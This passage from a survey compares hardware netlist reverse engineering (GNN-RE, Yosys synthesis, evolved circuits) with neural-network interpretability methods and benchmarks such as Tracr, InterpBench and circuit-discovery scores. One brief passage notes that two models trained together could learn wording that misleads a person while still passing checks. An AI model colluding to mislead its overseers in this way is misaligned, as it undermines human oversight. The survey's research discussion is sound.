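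Message passing accounts for much of this success. A simpler classifier that used the same starting vectors without message passing got 81.43% on the combined designs. GNN-RE also correctly labelled 87.28% of the gates in a carry-skip adder, a type of adder absent from its training set. Its most common mistake was to label a multiplier's gates as an adder's, which is understandable because a multiplier does a lot of addition.

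Finding where one module ends and the next begins is the harder part of the task, and Alrahis and colleagues tested this only on their own designs. The public benchmarks they used were single modules, such as a 128-bit adder. Some boundaries in those designs were very easy to find. For example, in one group of their designs, the adder and multiplier share only their inputs, so the graph is already in two separate pieces.

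Karadağ and colleagues add that GNN-RE's test netlists had no logic merged across module boundaries, although synthesis tools often do this to save gates. They also could not reproduce the key results of GNN-RE or of AppGNN, its successor for approximate circuits. However, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong Code, Right Structure*, retrained GNN-RE on its original designs and obtained 97.10%, so the basic result seems sound. When they rebuilt the test adders and multipliers with different internal architectures, the figure fell to 92.78%.

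### Approximate arithmetic

A trained neural network often computes a function only approximately, so it is useful to know how GNN-RE performs on circuits that do the same. Engineers sometimes build inexact adders to save power and chip area, for example in image compression. One design adds the high bits normally but ORs the low bits. With two low bits treated this way, 7 + 5 (binary 0111 + 0101) gives 11 (binary 1011) instead of 12, because the low halves, 11 and 01, OR to 11, and the high halves, 01 and 01, add to 10.

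Bücher, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) found in *AppGNN* that GNN-RE's average accuracy fell from 98% on exact adders to 53% on approximate ones. Accuracy dropped as the approximation became more aggressive, and was 0% on some adders. A tool that matches repeated bitslices to a library also identified different parts in an exact 16-bit adder than in an approximate one.

AppGNN still builds its training set only from exact circuits, but it includes incomplete copies of them, made by sampling the nodes in their graphs. This raised accuracy to 81% on approximate adders designed by an evolutionary algorithm. A network can therefore learn to tolerate a kind of approximation without training on examples of it.

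The result probably overstates what would carry over to neural networks. Approximate adders still work on binary numbers with ordinary gates, whereas the addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B work with remainders instead of carries. If simplifying a familiar design can nearly halve GNN-RE's accuracy, an unfamiliar algorithm is likely to be even harder to label.

### Where the labels come from

Hardware researchers with source code can produce as many labelled netlists as they want. Cai and colleagues describe synthesising a design with its module boundaries intact, recording which module each gate came from, then flattening the netlist while keeping the labels. This way of labelling helps explain why researchers like to test on netlists without merged logic. If the synthesis tool merged a gate from an adder with one from a comparator, neither label would quite fit the resulting gate.

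Source code for realistic designs is scarce because companies keep it secret. Cai and colleagues had two language models write new designs from functional specifications. They didn't check that the designs worked, because they expected a faulty design to keep much of the structure of a correct one after synthesis. On the GNN-RE benchmark, training on these designs gave an average accuracy of 96.87% over five runs, almost as high as the 97.10% from verified designs.

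The type of fault matters, though. Errors in a memory interface stayed close to the affected data paths, while errors in a processor's control core spread across states and outputs and changed the structure much more.

Labelling a different chip was also harder. Cai and colleagues generated training designs from the specifications of one small system-on-chip, then tested on another with a different architecture. Accuracy was 56.90% when they chose the training designs at random and 84.46% when they kept only designs whose netlists closely resembled the originals. Even then, a score that weights every type of block equally reached only 55%, so the network did much worse on some of the smaller blocks.

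### Using an opaque model to explain a circuit

Graph neural networks are hard to interpret, but the usual defense of using one to explain a netlist is that another program can check its guesses, so nobody has to trust the network. For example, if the network labels a group of gates as an adder, a solver can try to prove that the group performs addition.

*Target Circuit Matching in Large-Scale Netlists Using GNN-Based Region Prediction* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding copies of a known component in transistor-level netlists of memory circuits. A graph neural network estimates how likely each region is to contain the component, and an exact matching algorithm searches the most promising regions first. The training examples include near misses, such as regions that contain only part of the component or have the wrong type of transistor.

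In a circuit with 26,430 nodes, this method found all 1,024 copies of one component in about four minutes, while exact matching alone took nearly two hours. A bad guess can waste time but can't create a false match. The guesses are less useful for very common components. They saved only 3% of the time in a search for inverters, which had 2,616 copies.

Language models also work better on netlists with a separate checker. In Efe and colleagues' method, an agent whose rewrite fails the check gets a counterexample and can try again up to twice. If it still fails, the original gates stay in place, so an incorrect rewrite never enters the final description. When Claude Haiku 5.5 rewrote the pieces in a single reply without checks, it recovered 2 of 5 designs, compared with 4 under the full method.

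*RTLREX* also separates guessing from checking. A language model chooses which analysis tools to run and proposes descriptions, and an independent procedure tries to prove them. In one netlist, it was unclear whether the circuit treated the sum of two inputs as a signed number. The model chose tests around the point where the signed and unsigned readings differ. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512, which showed that the circuit used a signed 10-bit number. RTLREX recovered equivalent descriptions of all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest. It counts a proof that runs out of time as inconclusive, whereas an earlier tool, WolFEx, could count it as a success.

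But a correct description may not explain the circuit. A gate-by-gate copy of a netlist would pass the equivalence check, so Efe and colleagues also required a description to remove more than 60% of the netlist's Boolean operators. To test whether compression made a circuit easier to understand, they asked Haiku questions about 42 equivalent versions of one small controller. Haiku answered 44% of the questions correctly for versions with less than 20% of the operators removed, and 82–87% for versions with at least 40% removed.

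A language model may also recognise a design instead of working it out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered a public serial controller from its whole netlist in four of five attempts. After Efe and colleagues changed the controller's protocol in four places, the model failed all five times.

Even success on a practical task can be misleading, because an agent can find defects in a netlist without reading much of the circuit. In *HWRE-Bench*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find eight planted defects in a 2,072-cell netlist with the help of a specification. With the original instructions, GPT-6.1-sol spent 33% of its tool calls analysing the netlist and passed in 6 of 9 valid runs. With shorter instructions that described the netlist as a black box and asked for a reference model, it spent 2% of its calls on the netlist and passed in 3 of 5 valid runs, though both samples are small.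 In those runs, it wrote a model from the specification and compared its outputs with the netlist's.

GNN-RE is also limited as a tool for finding Trojans because it assigns every gate to one of the classes it was trained on. It would label a Trojan's gates as an adder, control logic or another of those classes. Proving that the real adders add would not expose the mistake. Alrahis and colleagues leave detecting malicious parts to future work.

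### Models that read other models

The counterpart in interpretability is a model trained to read another model's weights or activations. Graph neural networks suit both netlists and weights because neither the gates in a netlist nor the neurons in a layer have a meaningful order, and a graph neural network's labels do not depend on the order in which a file lists them. Alrahis and colleagues criticise earlier learning methods for netlists, which arranged gates in fixed-size matrices, because their accuracy depended on the arrangement. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas et al., 2024) treats neurons as nodes and attaches the weights to the edges.

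The weights are essential because every neuron in a fully connected layer has the same neighbours, so the plain averaging used on the 2-bit adder would send all of them the same message. GNN-RE had a milder form of this problem. When Alrahis and colleagues extended each gate's neighbourhood from two steps to four, the network got worse at labelling the small control blocks because messages from the surrounding adders and multipliers outweighed the local ones.

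A greater obstacle is the lack of labelled examples. Researchers can easily label a whole network with something they can measure or control, such as its accuracy, its training data or whether they planted a backdoor in it. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) predicted accuracy very well from simple statistics of the weights in a collection of 120,000 small image networks. But this doesn't explain what any neuron does. GNN-RE learned from a label on every gate, and training a neural network doesn't ordinarily provide such labels for its neurons.

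Researchers can compile source code into labelled binaries as easily as they can synthesise labelled netlists, so the netlist comparison has no advantage over the software comparison here. The closest equivalent for neural networks is to compile a known program into a transformer's weights, but the result may not resemble a trained network.

Cai and colleagues' success with faulty designs suggests that the labels don't have to be perfect. But they knew what each module was supposed to be because they had asked for it, and they could compare its netlist with a reference. A researcher who trains a network to add knows the task, but not which neurons handle the carries or whether the network uses carries at all.

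Some methods for reading activations do not need labels. For example, Fraser-Taliente et al. and Tigges et al. score a description by how well a second model can use it, either to rebuild an activation or to recognise text that makes a neuron fire.

These tests can also check an opaque reader, but they are weaker than the checks available for netlists. They cover only the texts that researchers try. Two models trained together could also learn wording that helps rebuild an activation but would mislead a person. An equivalence proof doesn't have this weakness, because its success doesn't depend on how a language model arrived at its description of a circuit.

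## Hierarchy erased by synthesis and networks that may never have had any

Netlist algorithms search for registers, adders and cores because engineers designed the chip with those parts. Karadağ and colleagues describe the field's aim as reintroducing abstractions that design and manufacturing removed. The most serious objection to the comparison is that nobody designs the internal parts of a trained network, so there may be no abstractions to reintroduce. How much this matters depends on what structure survives synthesis, and on whether machines that nobody planned also have modules.

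### What synthesis erases

Flattening alone does limited damage. According to YosysHQ's *Working with hierarchy*, the tool normally leaves a small marker for each module it dissolves, which can record where the module was in the source code. The optimisations that follow do more harm. Suppose one copy of the 2-bit adder always adds 1, so `w2` is fixed at 1 and `w3` at 0. Its seven gates then shrink to three:

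```
w7  = NOT(w4)
w8  = XOR(w1, w4)
w11 = AND(w1, w4)
```

The circuit still adds 1 correctly, but it no longer contains the full-adder carry that a bitslice library would recognise.

Synthesis can change what a module's inputs and outputs mean even when it keeps the module boundaries. YosysHQ's *Optimization passes* describes a command that does this by carrying constants, unused signals and tied-together signals across boundaries. If a chip uses the module `add_reg` forty times, Yosys normally stores one definition for all forty, so it can't simplify the module for a single use. Another command gives each use its own definition, after which the copies can diverge. According to YosysHQ, sharing a definition preserves the design's modularity but prevents some optimisations.

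Synthesis can also merge parts. Suppose a designer writes a circuit that outputs $a + b$ when a control wire is 1 and $a + c$ when it is 0. A direct translation has two adders and a multiplexer that picks one of the sums. Since the circuit uses only one sum at a time, Yosys can keep one adder and move the multiplexer in front of it to choose between $b$ and $c$. If the two additions came from different modules, the remaining adder belongs to both, so an algorithm that assigns every gate to one module will mislabel it.

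Synthesis tools can also move registers. Charles Leiserson and James Saxe devised algorithms for retiming, which *Retiming Synchronous Circuits Documentation* describes as adding registers at some points in a circuit and removing them at others without changing its behaviour. In the 2-bit adder, the flip-flop `w14` stores the OR of `w9` and `w10`. A tool could instead store `w9` and `w10` separately and compute the OR afterwards. The output would be the same in every cycle, but the circuit would have four flip-flops instead of three, and no group of them would hold the sum for a word-recovery program to find.

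### Why so much survives

Retiming is optional in Yosys. For one family of FPGAs, YosysHQ's *synth_xilinx -dff to work with abc too*, a change to the tool's code, lists it as a setting users must turn on. Without it, the tool can rearrange gates between flip-flops and remove redundant flip-flops, but each remaining flip-flop must still receive the same next value. Most registers therefore stay where the designer put them, which helps explain why DANA can find so many.

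The optimisation is also fairly local. According to YosysHQ's *Technology mapping*, Yosys calls the logic tool ABC on pieces of logic extracted from the design, not on the whole design. A synthesis tool also starts from a modular description, and there is no reason for it to mix the gates of two blocks that share no signals. A fully connected neural network starts with no such separation.

Yosys also has two commands that show the difference between recovering a structure and constructing one. The command `recover_names` runs a step that loses the names of wires, then uses simulation and a logic solver to work out which wire in the result matches which wire in the original. Because it has the original to compare with, each name it restores is either right or wrong. The command `submod` moves any cells that the user has labelled into a new module. YosysHQ suggests it for reverse engineering,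 since it can create a hierarchy in a flat design, but it would also group forty unrelated gates if the user labelled them. A module boundary constructed this way can be judged only by how useful it is, not by whether it matches one that was there before.

### What it means to say that a network has no modules

People who doubt that neural networks have modules may mean different things. A network could have had modules and lost them, which would be the closest parallel to synthesis. This might happen if separate parts formed early in training and later merged. Checkpoints saved during training could show this, whereas someone who buys a finished chip has no earlier versions of the design to inspect.

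Alternatively, a network could still have modules that formed without anyone planning them. Filan and colleagues' comparisons with shuffled weights give some support to this, as does the group of attention heads Wang described that copy repeated text. In that case, the analyst is recovering something real, although no design document describes it.

The remaining possibility is that the network never had modules. This is hard to establish, because a network can do two unrelated jobs with the same neurons. Take a network that only has to copy two inputs to two outputs, and does it like this:

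$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad h_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad y_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \quad y_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

Both hidden neurons carry both inputs, and the second layer undoes the mixing. The network has two modules, which are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and these channels don't interact. Sorting the neurons into groups would miss these modules because both neurons would fall into a single group.

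*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) points out that a task like this has far more mixed solutions than separate ones. Training doesn't normally favor the separate ones, so even a task with obvious parts can produce a network that isn't divided into those parts.

### Circuits that nobody designed

One way to check whether modules come automatically with gates and wires is to look at a netlist produced by blind search. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested such a search on a real FPGA. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal using a 10 × 10 block of cells in one corner of the chip. A genetic algorithm kept 50 candidate configurations of 1,800 bits each, loaded each onto the chip to measure how well it worked, and bred the next generation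 from the better ones with random changes. The circuit had no clock or other timing component, although one period of the input lasted about 100,000 times as long as a signal takes to pass through a cell. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit separated the tones perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope.

The wiring diagram of Thompson's evolved chip is a tangle of feedback loops without modules. Thompson did not find this surprising, since nothing in the search favoured modules. In his account, engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact because they could not design it otherwise. Evolution only requires measuring whether a change to the chip helps. The same is true of gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network.

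To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output, which ruled out about half the circuit. A program then held randomly chosen cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were left, and some of them had no wired path to the output. The logic output of one such cell connected to nothing, yet holding it constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. A fan-in cone would have missed them because the netlist did not fully describe the circuit.

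This problem mostly doesn't affect neural networks. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its performance, while a network's weights give almost the same results on any suitable computer. His difficulty with testing is more relevant to networks. His program couldn't detect the effect of fixing a single cell in one corner, but the effect of fixing all the cells there was obvious. Testing attention heads one at a time would have missed Wang's supporting heads in the same way.

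Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon published a cleaner case in 2005. They evolved simulated circuits of NAND gates, so the netlist described each circuit exactly. One goal was to compute

$$(x \oplus y)\,(z \oplus w).$$

When this goal stayed fixed, evolution produced working circuits that were not modular. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every 20 generations between this formula and $(x \oplus y) + (z \oplus w)$, which needs the same two XORs but combines them with OR. The circuits evolved a separate part for each XOR, so a small change at the end was enough to meet the new goal. When the goal stopped changing, the modules tended to break up again.

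An analyst could still explain one of the non-modular circuits in the sense of proving, by testing all 16 input combinations, that it computes the formula. The formula has three parts, but the gates might not divide into those parts, because one gate could help compute both XORs. An exact netlist therefore lets the analyst check a description of what the circuit does, but doesn't guarantee that the gates form modules that match the description.

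### An adder found by reinforcement learning

Automatic search doesn't always produce a tangle. In *PrefixRL* (2021), Roy, Raiman and colleagues at Nvidia trained a program by reinforcement learning to design fast adders. Such adders avoid waiting for a carry to pass through every column. For any block of neighbouring columns they compute two bits, $g$ if the block produces a carry by itself and $p$ if it would pass on a carry from below. Two adjacent blocks combine into a larger one:

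$$g = g_{\text{high}} + p_{\text{high}}\,g_{\text{low}}, \qquad p = p_{\text{high}}\,p_{\text{low}}$$

The 2-bit adder already uses the first formula in `w11 = w9 + w6·w5`. The blocks can be combined in many orders, so a 64-bit adder has a vast number of possible layouts. The program added and removed combining steps, and its reward depended on the area and delay of the resulting circuit. Its 64-bit adders took up to 30% less area than existing designs of the same speed.

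These adders would not match a textbook layout, but every combining step still has a clear meaning because the program could build adders only from such steps. An analyst who knows the formula could identify the steps one by one through functional matching, unless later optimisation removed the wires between them.

This circuit differs from Thompson's in what the search was allowed to build. Neural networks fall somewhere between the two. The architecture determines where attention heads and layers go, which gives an analyst some reliable boundaries, but training can set the weights inside them to almost anything.

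### Pressure towards modules

Kashtan and Alon's result also suggests that modularity depends on what the search rewards, and several groups have tried to add a reward that favors it. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks in simulation with a penalty for connections. These networks were significantly more modular than ones selected only for performance, and they adapted to new conditions more easily. Chip designers have a similar reason to limit connections, because wires take up space.

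Noise can also favor modularity. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved networks of binary elements that had to compute despite noise. When a task combined several simpler computations, the networks tended to evolve modules, each with its own error-correcting code.

Qian and colleagues tried the idea on ordinary neural networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each network learned four unrelated functions, each with one input and one output, so a perfectly modular network would have four separate channels. During training, the team added random noise to each neuron's activation $h_i$, with a variance proportional to $|h_i|^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, every neuron gets the same amount of noise, and the trained networks were as mixed as those without noise. With $\alpha = 1$ or $2$, where more active neurons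 are noisier, four modules appeared.

The reason can be seen in the extra error that the noise causes. For one hidden layer it is proportional to

$$\sum_i |h_i|^\alpha \sum_k w_{ki}^2,$$

where $w_{ki}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $i$ to output $k$. With $\alpha = 0$ this is just the sum of the squared weights. In the copying network above, the mixed solution has the same sum as one that keeps the two inputs apart, so the noise doesn't favour either.

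Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and only $x_1$ is on, with value 1. If the inputs stay apart, one neuron has activation 1 and the other 0, so the sum is 1. In the mixed network both neurons have activation 0.71, so the sum is 1.41 and the error from noise is 41% larger. This argument works because only one input is on at a time. When inputs were on together, the modules depended on nonlinear neurons, and linear networks stayed mixed. Neurons whose output levels off at high values also gave weaker modules than the usual kind of neuron did.

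Qian and colleagues still got modules when they replaced the noise with a fixed penalty on the product of activations and squared weights. Dropout also produced modules, because switching off an active neuron has a larger effect than switching off a less active one. This fits Filan and colleagues' earlier finding that dropout made networks more clusterable.

The modules also followed the structure of the task. When Qian and colleagues changed the task to require mixing two inputs before applying the functions, the network mixed them in its first layer and kept four channels afterwards. When the mixing had to come last, the network did it in the last layer.

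These networks are tiny, and they learned tasks that the researchers had built from independent parts. The method also needs a lot of data. For a network to learn that an output does not depend on an input, it needs training examples that have similar values for all the other inputs, and such examples become rarer with each input added. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples required grows roughly as $D\,m^D$, where $D$ is the number of functions and $m$ is the number of examples that one function would need alone. If $m$ is 10, four functions need on the order of 40,000 examples and eight need 800 million. Noise alone therefore seems unlikely to separate the parts of a task with hundreds of independent factors, though natural data may have regularities that make the job easier.

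### Building the modules in

A more direct approach rewards the measure of modularity itself. A network is easy to divide into $k$ groups if the $k$th-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix used in spectral clustering is low. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues while training small networks on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The networks became more clusterable, in absolute terms and relative to shuffled versions, and lost little accuracy. But computing eigenvalues is slow for large networks, so they used only three hidden layers of 64 neurons.

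They also tried a method that takes much less compute and acts only once, before training. It gives each neuron a random tag, weakens the connections between neurons with different tags, and strengthens the others so that the average size of the weights stays the same. With four tags, halving the weights between groups means multiplying those within groups by 2.5. The researchers set the module boundaries at random, and training determines what each module does.

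In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used a simpler penalty that favours weights within chosen clusters over weights between them. They found that clusters in ordinary pre-trained models were heavily entangled. Models trained with the penalty, including small language models, learned smaller and more separate circuits.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be exactly zero, which removed most of the connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed parts of a model until it could only just perform a chosen task, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

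For that task, the remaining circuit is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The model then outputs the matching mark. Across several tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error.

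Of the trained transformers described so far, this one comes closest to having the structure that netlist algorithms require. When each neuron has only a few inputs, fan-in cones stay small and the graph has gaps between its groups. However, the researchers chose the tasks that define the circuits, so the results do not show that the whole model divides into modules.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have. Larger sparse models offered a better balance of ability and interpretability than smaller ones, and early experiments linked a sparse model to an existing dense model to explain the dense one.

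Chip designers accept a milder version of this trade. They can mark a module in Yosys so that flattening leaves it intact, but they lose some optimisations. This only preserves boundaries the designers have already drawn, while sparse training has to make the network learn a different way to compute its outputs.

### Describing a machine without restoring a plan

One answer to the original objection is that an analyst doesn't need to recover a plan. The circuit that chose between $a + b$ and $a + c$ began as two adders and ended as one. An analyst who reports one adder with a multiplexer in front of it has not recovered what the designer wrote, but this description is correct and shorter. For many purposes it is also better, because it matches the actual circuit.

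Whether this is good enough depends on the analyst's goal. Karadağ and colleagues list several, including finding where on a chip to inject a fault and showing that a third-party design has no backdoors. The first requires only a rough map of one region, but ruling out backdoors or Trojans requires an account of every gate.

Olah thinks a network could be understood without modules in the usual sense. If researchers can find features with clear meanings, they can read each weight as a connection between two features, which he calls "the ultimate kind of modularity". That is reasonable for a circuit of a dozen parts, but nobody could read the connections between millions of features one at a time. The analyst would have to construct larger groups, even if training had not formed any.

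Constructed groups need stricter tests, since a command like `submod` will group any cells it is given. A good group should have few connections to the rest of the network. Its description should be shorter than a list of its parts and should predict what happens when someone changes the group. Two different groupings might pass all these tests. On a chip, the designer's files could show which one matches the original modules, but if a neural network never formed modules, no further fact would decide between them.

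A counter in a netlist is suspicious if the chip's specification doesn't call for one. A neural network has no specification for its internal parts, so researchers have to judge an unexpected mechanism by what it does.

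## Checking recovered modules against a known answer

Researchers can test whether a method recovers real modules by trying it on a system whose modules are already known. Open-source designs make this easy for hardware researchers. They label each gate by its module, as they would to train a graph neural network, but hide the labels from the method and use them only to score the groups of gates it finds.

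Module labels fit best when synthesis has not merged logic across modules, so a test with a clear answer tends to be easier than the real task. Tests on neural networks have the same problem.

### Four ways to score a grouping

Coverage is the share of gates that a program assigns to some recognised module. Per-gate accuracy is the share of gates with the right label, such as "adder". Neither measures whether the program grouped the right gates into each module.

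Purity does. For each recovered group, count the gates that come from its best-represented true module, then add up these counts and divide by the number of gates. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much a gate's recovered group reveals about its true module. With recovered groups $R_k$, true modules $T_j$ and $N$ gates, purity and a common form of NMI are

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |R_k \cap T_j|, \qquad \text{NMI} = \frac{2\,[H(R) + H(T) - H(R,T)]}{H(R)+H(T)}.$$

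$H$ is the entropy, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where each $p$ is the share of gates in one group. For $H(R,T)$, each $p$ is the share of gates that are in both a given recovered group and a given true module.

Suppose a netlist holds two separate full adders, each with two XORs, two ANDs and an OR. A program divides these ten gates into groups and labels every group "adder":

| Recovered groups | Coverage | Accuracy | Purity | NMI |
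|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two full adders | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The four XORs; the six ANDs and ORs | 100% | 100% | 0.5 | 0 |
| One adder plus a gate from the other; the remaining four gates | 100% | 100% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Ten groups of one gate | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.46 |
| Four gates from each adder, with two gates left out | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, purity and NMI count only the eight assigned gates. That result has the lowest coverage, but it would help an analyst much more than sorting the gates by type, which doesn't show which gates belong to which adder.

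Purity has a weakness too, since a program can get a perfect score by putting every gate in its own group. NMI penalises this, but it can still be high for groups that mix modules when there are many modules. On the DES encryption design, for example, each of DANA's 120-bit groups mixed three registers, the largest of which had 56 bits, so purity was only about 56/120, or 0.47. NMI was still 0.84, because knowing a flip-flop's group narrows its possible registers from 48 to three.

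So it makes little sense to compare DANA's NMI with the 45% to 93% coverage that Subramanyan and colleagues reported, or with GNN-RE's accuracy of almost 99%.

### Rerunning twenty years of hardware papers

A good score is also more convincing if someone else can reproduce it. Karadağ and colleagues surveyed 187 papers, 77 of them about netlists, and tried to rerun the published work. Only 31 papers offered public code or data, and two of these shared a package, which left 30 packages to examine. Two research assistants spent at least six hours on each package before giving up on it, and did not ask its creators for help running it.

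Five packages were inaccessible. All 20 available tools ran, although 14 needed adjustments first. Eighteen papers had both a working tool and testable results, and the team reproduced the key results of seven. One of the seven, the study of the iPhone's vibration controller, shares authors with the survey.

The survey emphasises that seven papers are only 4% of the 187. Most of the others were never tested, so seven out of 18 is a fairer measure of how often a test succeeded. Most of the failures were due to missing materials.

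Of the papers from 2021 to 2025, 24% released something, up from 9% of earlier ones. The rate was 7% for papers with authors from industry and 10% for those with defence funding or affiliations.

A result can be reproducible even if the test is unrealistic. Some methods for identifying modules assume that the netlist has no errors and has already been partitioned perfectly. Others are tested only on arithmetic, so the tests leave out logic that might cause false detections or very long running times. Karadağ and colleagues recommend adding realistic errors to test netlists and synthesising each design with several optimisation settings.

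### Compiling a program into a transformer

Nobody can look up the design of an ordinary language model, but researchers can build small transformers to a design of their own. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are in RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed around the operations a transformer can perform. This one computes what fraction of the letters so far are x:

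```
is_x  = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
out   = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input `xacx`, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

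1. It draws the program as a graph of operations.
2. It works out which values each variable can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. Operations on single positions become MLP blocks, and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.
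6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled example has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer. An MLP block computes the `is_x` values and an attention head averages them. The model also has one attention layer and one MLP layer that do nothing, because the architecture requires the two kinds to alternate.

Tracr compiles a program into a transformer, much as synthesis compiles a hardware description into a netlist, and it leaves a complete record of what each component is for. But the compiled transformer doesn't look much like a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero and none of its features are in superposition.

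Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition. However, any component that was entirely zero before compression remained zero.

### Training a transformer to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to use the same circuit as a compiled one. They assign each part of the circuit to one attention head or MLP block, then train with interchange interventions. These run the model on one input but replace a component's activation with its value on another input.

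In the example above, the first input could be `xacx` and the second `aaaa`. Replacing the values in the component that holds `is_x` with those from `aaaa` should then change the final output from 1/2 to 0. Training penalises the new model whenever its output differs from the compiled model's under the same swap.

This is not enough, because heads outside the circuit could still affect the output. The method therefore adds a second penalty whenever swapping the activation of one of these heads changes the output. The main models trained this way passed every test of both kinds on held-out inputs. Models trained without the second penalty often had heads outside the circuit that affected the answer.

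InterpBench contains 86 of these models, 85 that follow compiled programs and one that follows a simplified version of a circuit other researchers had proposed for GPT-2. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained models. On 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues removed the components that a standard circuit-discovery method had rejected. After the removal, the accuracy of InterpBench's models tracked that of ordinary models more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's models did.

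The known answer is not perfect, though. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit sometimes mattered. This is probably because the second penalty still lets such a component contribute a constant, which swapping preserves and zeroing removes.

### Current scores for circuit discovery

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results on these models. It adds eight cases to InterpBench and tests methods on 16 cases. Each method must identify which connections between components belong to the circuit.

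ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each removal from gradients, which is faster. EAP-IG averages gradients from several points between two inputs. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over all the connections at once.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. In the table, precision is the share of a method's chosen connections that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the method finds. For both measures, a method could choose no more connections than the true circuit has. All figures are medians from Tan and colleagues.

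| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

A recovered circuit can thus have an AUROC near 1 and still miss over 40% of the right connections. The score is misleading because true circuits are small, with a median of 5.7% of the connections. For example, suppose 15 of 262 connections are true. If 12 false connections rank above all the true ones and the other 235 rank below them, AUROC is 0.95, but only three of the 15 top-ranked connections are true, a precision of 0.2.

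Tan and colleagues also did for transformers what GNN-RE does for netlists. They trained a graph neural network on 25 models with known circuits and used it to label connections in the 16 test models. Its median AUROC was 0.946, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.46. The graph helped much more than one would think judging by AUROC alone, which fell only to 0.926 without message passing, while precision fell to 0.38 and recall to 0.30.

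Researchers can also judge a circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour when everything else is disabled. A score of 1 means that circuits of all sizes preserve the behaviour fully. Subnetwork probing averaged 0.95 and EAP 0.83, although EAP found more of the right connections. Tan and colleagues explain that a circuit can preserve behaviour without containing the known connections.

This matters because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so behaviour is the main score available. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that overlap can't stand in for behaviour either, since two circuits can overlap heavily without both preserving the behaviour. It also describes the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers synthetic and pretrained models.

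The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still listed the lack of accepted metrics as a basic problem of the field. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes comparisons easier by putting thirteen discovery algorithms into one library with six shared diagnostics and matched baselines. Hardware reverse engineering has no equivalent, and Karadağ and colleagues suggest machine learning's shared benchmarks as a model.

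### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Known answers can also test methods from outside both fields. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its netlist, including 3,510 transistors that act as switches. The reconstruction was accurate enough to simulate the processor as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

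Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method to the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |
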